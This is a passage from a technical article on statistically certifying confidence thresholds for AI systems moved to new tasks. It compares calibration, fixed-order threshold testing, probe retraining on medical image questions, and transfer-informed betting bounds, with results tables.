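Fitting a calibration map takes far fewer labels because the number needed doesn't depend on this gap. In Shen's study, the 200 labels that certified three of the 22 combinations at a 20% budget were enough for Platt scaling to bring ECE below 0.1 in 21 of them. Shen points out that an operator can use the same labels to fit a strictly increasing map and certify the threshold, because such a map preserves the confidence ranking. This isn't true of isotonic regression, because the labels determine which confidence levels it merges.

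### Testing fewer thresholds

Some researchers skip the correction for the number of candidates. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) does so openly and therefore claims no guarantee for the threshold it selects. There are also valid ways to avoid most of the extra labeling that the correction requires.

One option is to test thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the strictest, and stop at the first failure. Each test can then use the full $\delta$. A threshold that exceeds the budget can be certified only if the first such threshold in the order passes its test, which has probability at most $\delta$.

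This method can fail at the start because the strictest threshold may accept too few answers to pass. To pass with a 5% error budget at 90% probability, that threshold must accept at least 45 answers. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* tested 0.99 first, but no language in MASSIVE had more than 26 accepted requests at that threshold, so the procedure stopped at its first step. Zong and colleagues instead start from several points in the order and divide $\delta$ only by the number of starting points.

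An operator can also choose a threshold using some of the labels and certify it on the rest. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) did this for a system that uses formal proofs to check answers to mathematics problems, and certified a threshold in 12 of 20 random splits of the data.

The single candidate can also come from the old task. An operator could reuse a threshold fitted on the old task, or a preset threshold with the old calibration map, and use all the new labels to test it. The threshold need not mean the same thing on the new task, because the new labels will probably reveal a serious failure. With 100 accepted answers and a 10% risk budget, the threshold passes if at most four answers are wrong. A threshold with a true risk of 2% would pass about 95% of the time, and one with a true risk of 5% would pass about 44% of the time.

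### Should labels improve the score or certify it?

A confidence score that ranks answers better is easier to certify, so it may be worth using some of the labels to improve the score. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) tested this on questions about medical images. Five open models answered the questions, and a separate probe for each model, trained on 20,000 questions about everyday photographs, estimated whether the answer was correct.

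The table compares two ways for a hospital to use its own labels. The hospital can use all of them to certify a threshold for the existing probe, or train a new probe on half and certify its threshold on the other half. The models that answered the questions stayed the same. The figures are certified coverage at a 20% budget on SLAKE, a set of questions about CT, MRI and X-ray images, averaged over five samples of labels. Samples where no threshold could be certified count as zero.

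| Model | Accuracy | 500 labels, existing probe | 500 labels, new probe | 1,000 labels, existing probe | 1,000 labels, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 72.3% | 5.7% | 43.0% | 30.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.4% | 48.7% | 5.1% | 54.1% | 64.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 64.6% | 15.0% | 18.9% | 38.2% | 52.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 51.8% | 0% | 4.2% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 47.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

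With 1,000 labels, the new probe did better for every model that received any certificate. With 500, the better choice depended on the model. Qwen3-VL-8B already had a useful probe, and 500 labels were too few to certify a new one reliably. A second type of probe gave less consistent results. With 1,000 labels, for example, retraining it reduced Gemma's certified coverage from 49.6% to 35.8%.

On PATH-VQA, a set of pathology questions, the existing probes had no certified coverage with any number of labels tested. With 2,500 labels, a new probe gave Qwen3-VL-8B certified coverage of 28.9%.

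At a 10% budget, only a few models received certificates, mainly on SLAKE, and at 5% none did. The study tested 100 candidate thresholds with a bound slightly looser than Clopper–Pearson, so to be certified at 5%, a threshold had to accept at least 168 labelled answers, even if all of them were correct.

The certificates were reliable, though. With a 20% risk limit, certified thresholds for single models exceeded the limit on test questions in 1 of 210 cases, while thresholds fitted without a certificate exceeded it in 409 of 778, or 53%. A preset threshold of 0.8 on the raw scores of the two existing probes exceeded the limit in 12 of the 28 cases in which it accepted any answers, and the operator could not identify those 12 from the unlabelled scores.

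Khanmohammadi and colleagues also show that 1,000 labels can carry less information than 1,000 independent ones would. SLAKE has about 12 questions per image, and answers about the same image are likely to be right or wrong together. When the researchers treated each question as independent and combined all five models, certified coverage was 37.6% for the new probe and 6.8% for the existing one. These figures apply to new questions about the same images. For questions about new images, the sample should be counted in images instead of questions, and coverage fell to 30.6% for the new probe and zero for the existing one.

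### Using the old task to tighten the bound

A certificate for the new task requires labels from that task, but labels from the old task can make them more informative. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (Basu, 2026) proposes a method called *transfer-informed betting*.

Betting is an alternative to the Clopper–Pearson bound. To test whether the risk could be as high as $m$, imagine a gambler who starts with \$1 and bets that errors are rarer than that. Let $X$ be 1 if the system accepts an answer and it is wrong, and 0 otherwise. After each labelled example, the gambler's money is multiplied by

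$$1 + b\,(m - X),$$

where $b$ is the size of the bet. With $m = 0.10$ and $b = 0.5$, the money grows by 5% after an example without an error and falls by 45% after an error. If the true risk is 10%, the average factor is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the game is fair. The chance of ever reaching \$10 from \$1 in a fair game is at most 10%. If the gambler does reach \$10, one can therefore rule out a risk of 10% with 90% confidence. Repeating this for many values of $m$ gives an upper bound.

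The best bet depends on the true risk, which the gambler has to learn. Basu's plain version starts from an assumed error rate of 50%, so it bets badly on roughly the first 20 examples. The transfer-informed version starts from the error rate on the old task and gives it the same weight as 50 examples from the new task. As new labels arrive, the old error rate counts for less.

If the old task is misleading, the poor starting estimate makes the bound looser but not invalid. When the true risk is $m$, the game is fair for any bet the gambler sets before seeing the next example. Basu's claim that the bound is never looser than the plain one when the two tasks match exactly can hold only on average, because a larger bet loses more if the first few examples happen to include errors.

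The guarantee still requires labelled examples from the same population as future inputs. The operator must also finalize the statistics from the old task before looking at the new labels.

Basu tested the method on a system that reuses stored responses when a classifier is confident about what a user wants. The old task was a sample of 1,102 requests from MASSIVE. The new one was NyayaBench v2, with 134 labelled requests for calibration and 146 for testing. The table gives test coverage for certificates at 90% probability. Hoeffding's bound is a simpler and usually looser alternative.

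| Bound | 5% budget | 10% budget | 15% budget | 20% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | none | 3.4% | 18.5% | 26.0% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 5.5% | 18.5% | 23.3% | 32.9% |
| Plain betting | 5.5% | 18.5% | 26.0% | 41.1% |
| Transfer-informed betting | 6.9% | 18.5% | 26.0% | 41.1% |

At the 10% budget, the method achieved a 5.4-fold increase in coverage over Hoeffding's bound, which the abstract highlights, but plain betting and Clopper–Pearson did equally well. Transfer helped only at the 5% budget, where the system answered 10 of the 146 test requests instead of 8.

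Basu's budget limits the share of all requests that the system both accepts and gets wrong, whereas the risk used so far is the error rate among accepted requests. At 18.5% coverage, a 10% limit on all requests would allow up to 54% of the accepted ones to be wrong. Applying the same method to accepted requests alone would give a more useful guarantee, but with far fewer examples.

### When a certificate stops applying

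A certificate puts an upper bound on the average error rate for future inputs from the same population as the labelled ones. It doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is correct, and it depends on the accuracy of the labels. In the medical study, another language model judged whether most answers were correct, so the certificates bound the rate of disagreement with that judge.

If the population changes, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, Khanmohammadi and colleagues say that a hospital would have to label and certify again if it changed its scanner, its mix of patients or the style of its questions. A new prompt or a new version of the model also voids the guarantee.

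An operator can allow for some drift by accepting lower coverage. Basu tested a bound that stays valid if the error rate it limits rises by up to one percentage point. On MASSIVE, with a 10% budget, adding this allowance reduced coverage from 73.8% to 62.7%. The operator would still need new labels to find out whether the actual change exceeded the allowance.

Certifying again can take fewer labels than the first time if the operator keeps the old threshold, because there is only one candidate to test. For a 10% budget, the operator needs at least 29 new accepted answers, all correct, compared with 57 when testing 20 candidates. If the old threshold fails, the operator can look for a new one, but that requires fresh labels or a correction for the extra tests.
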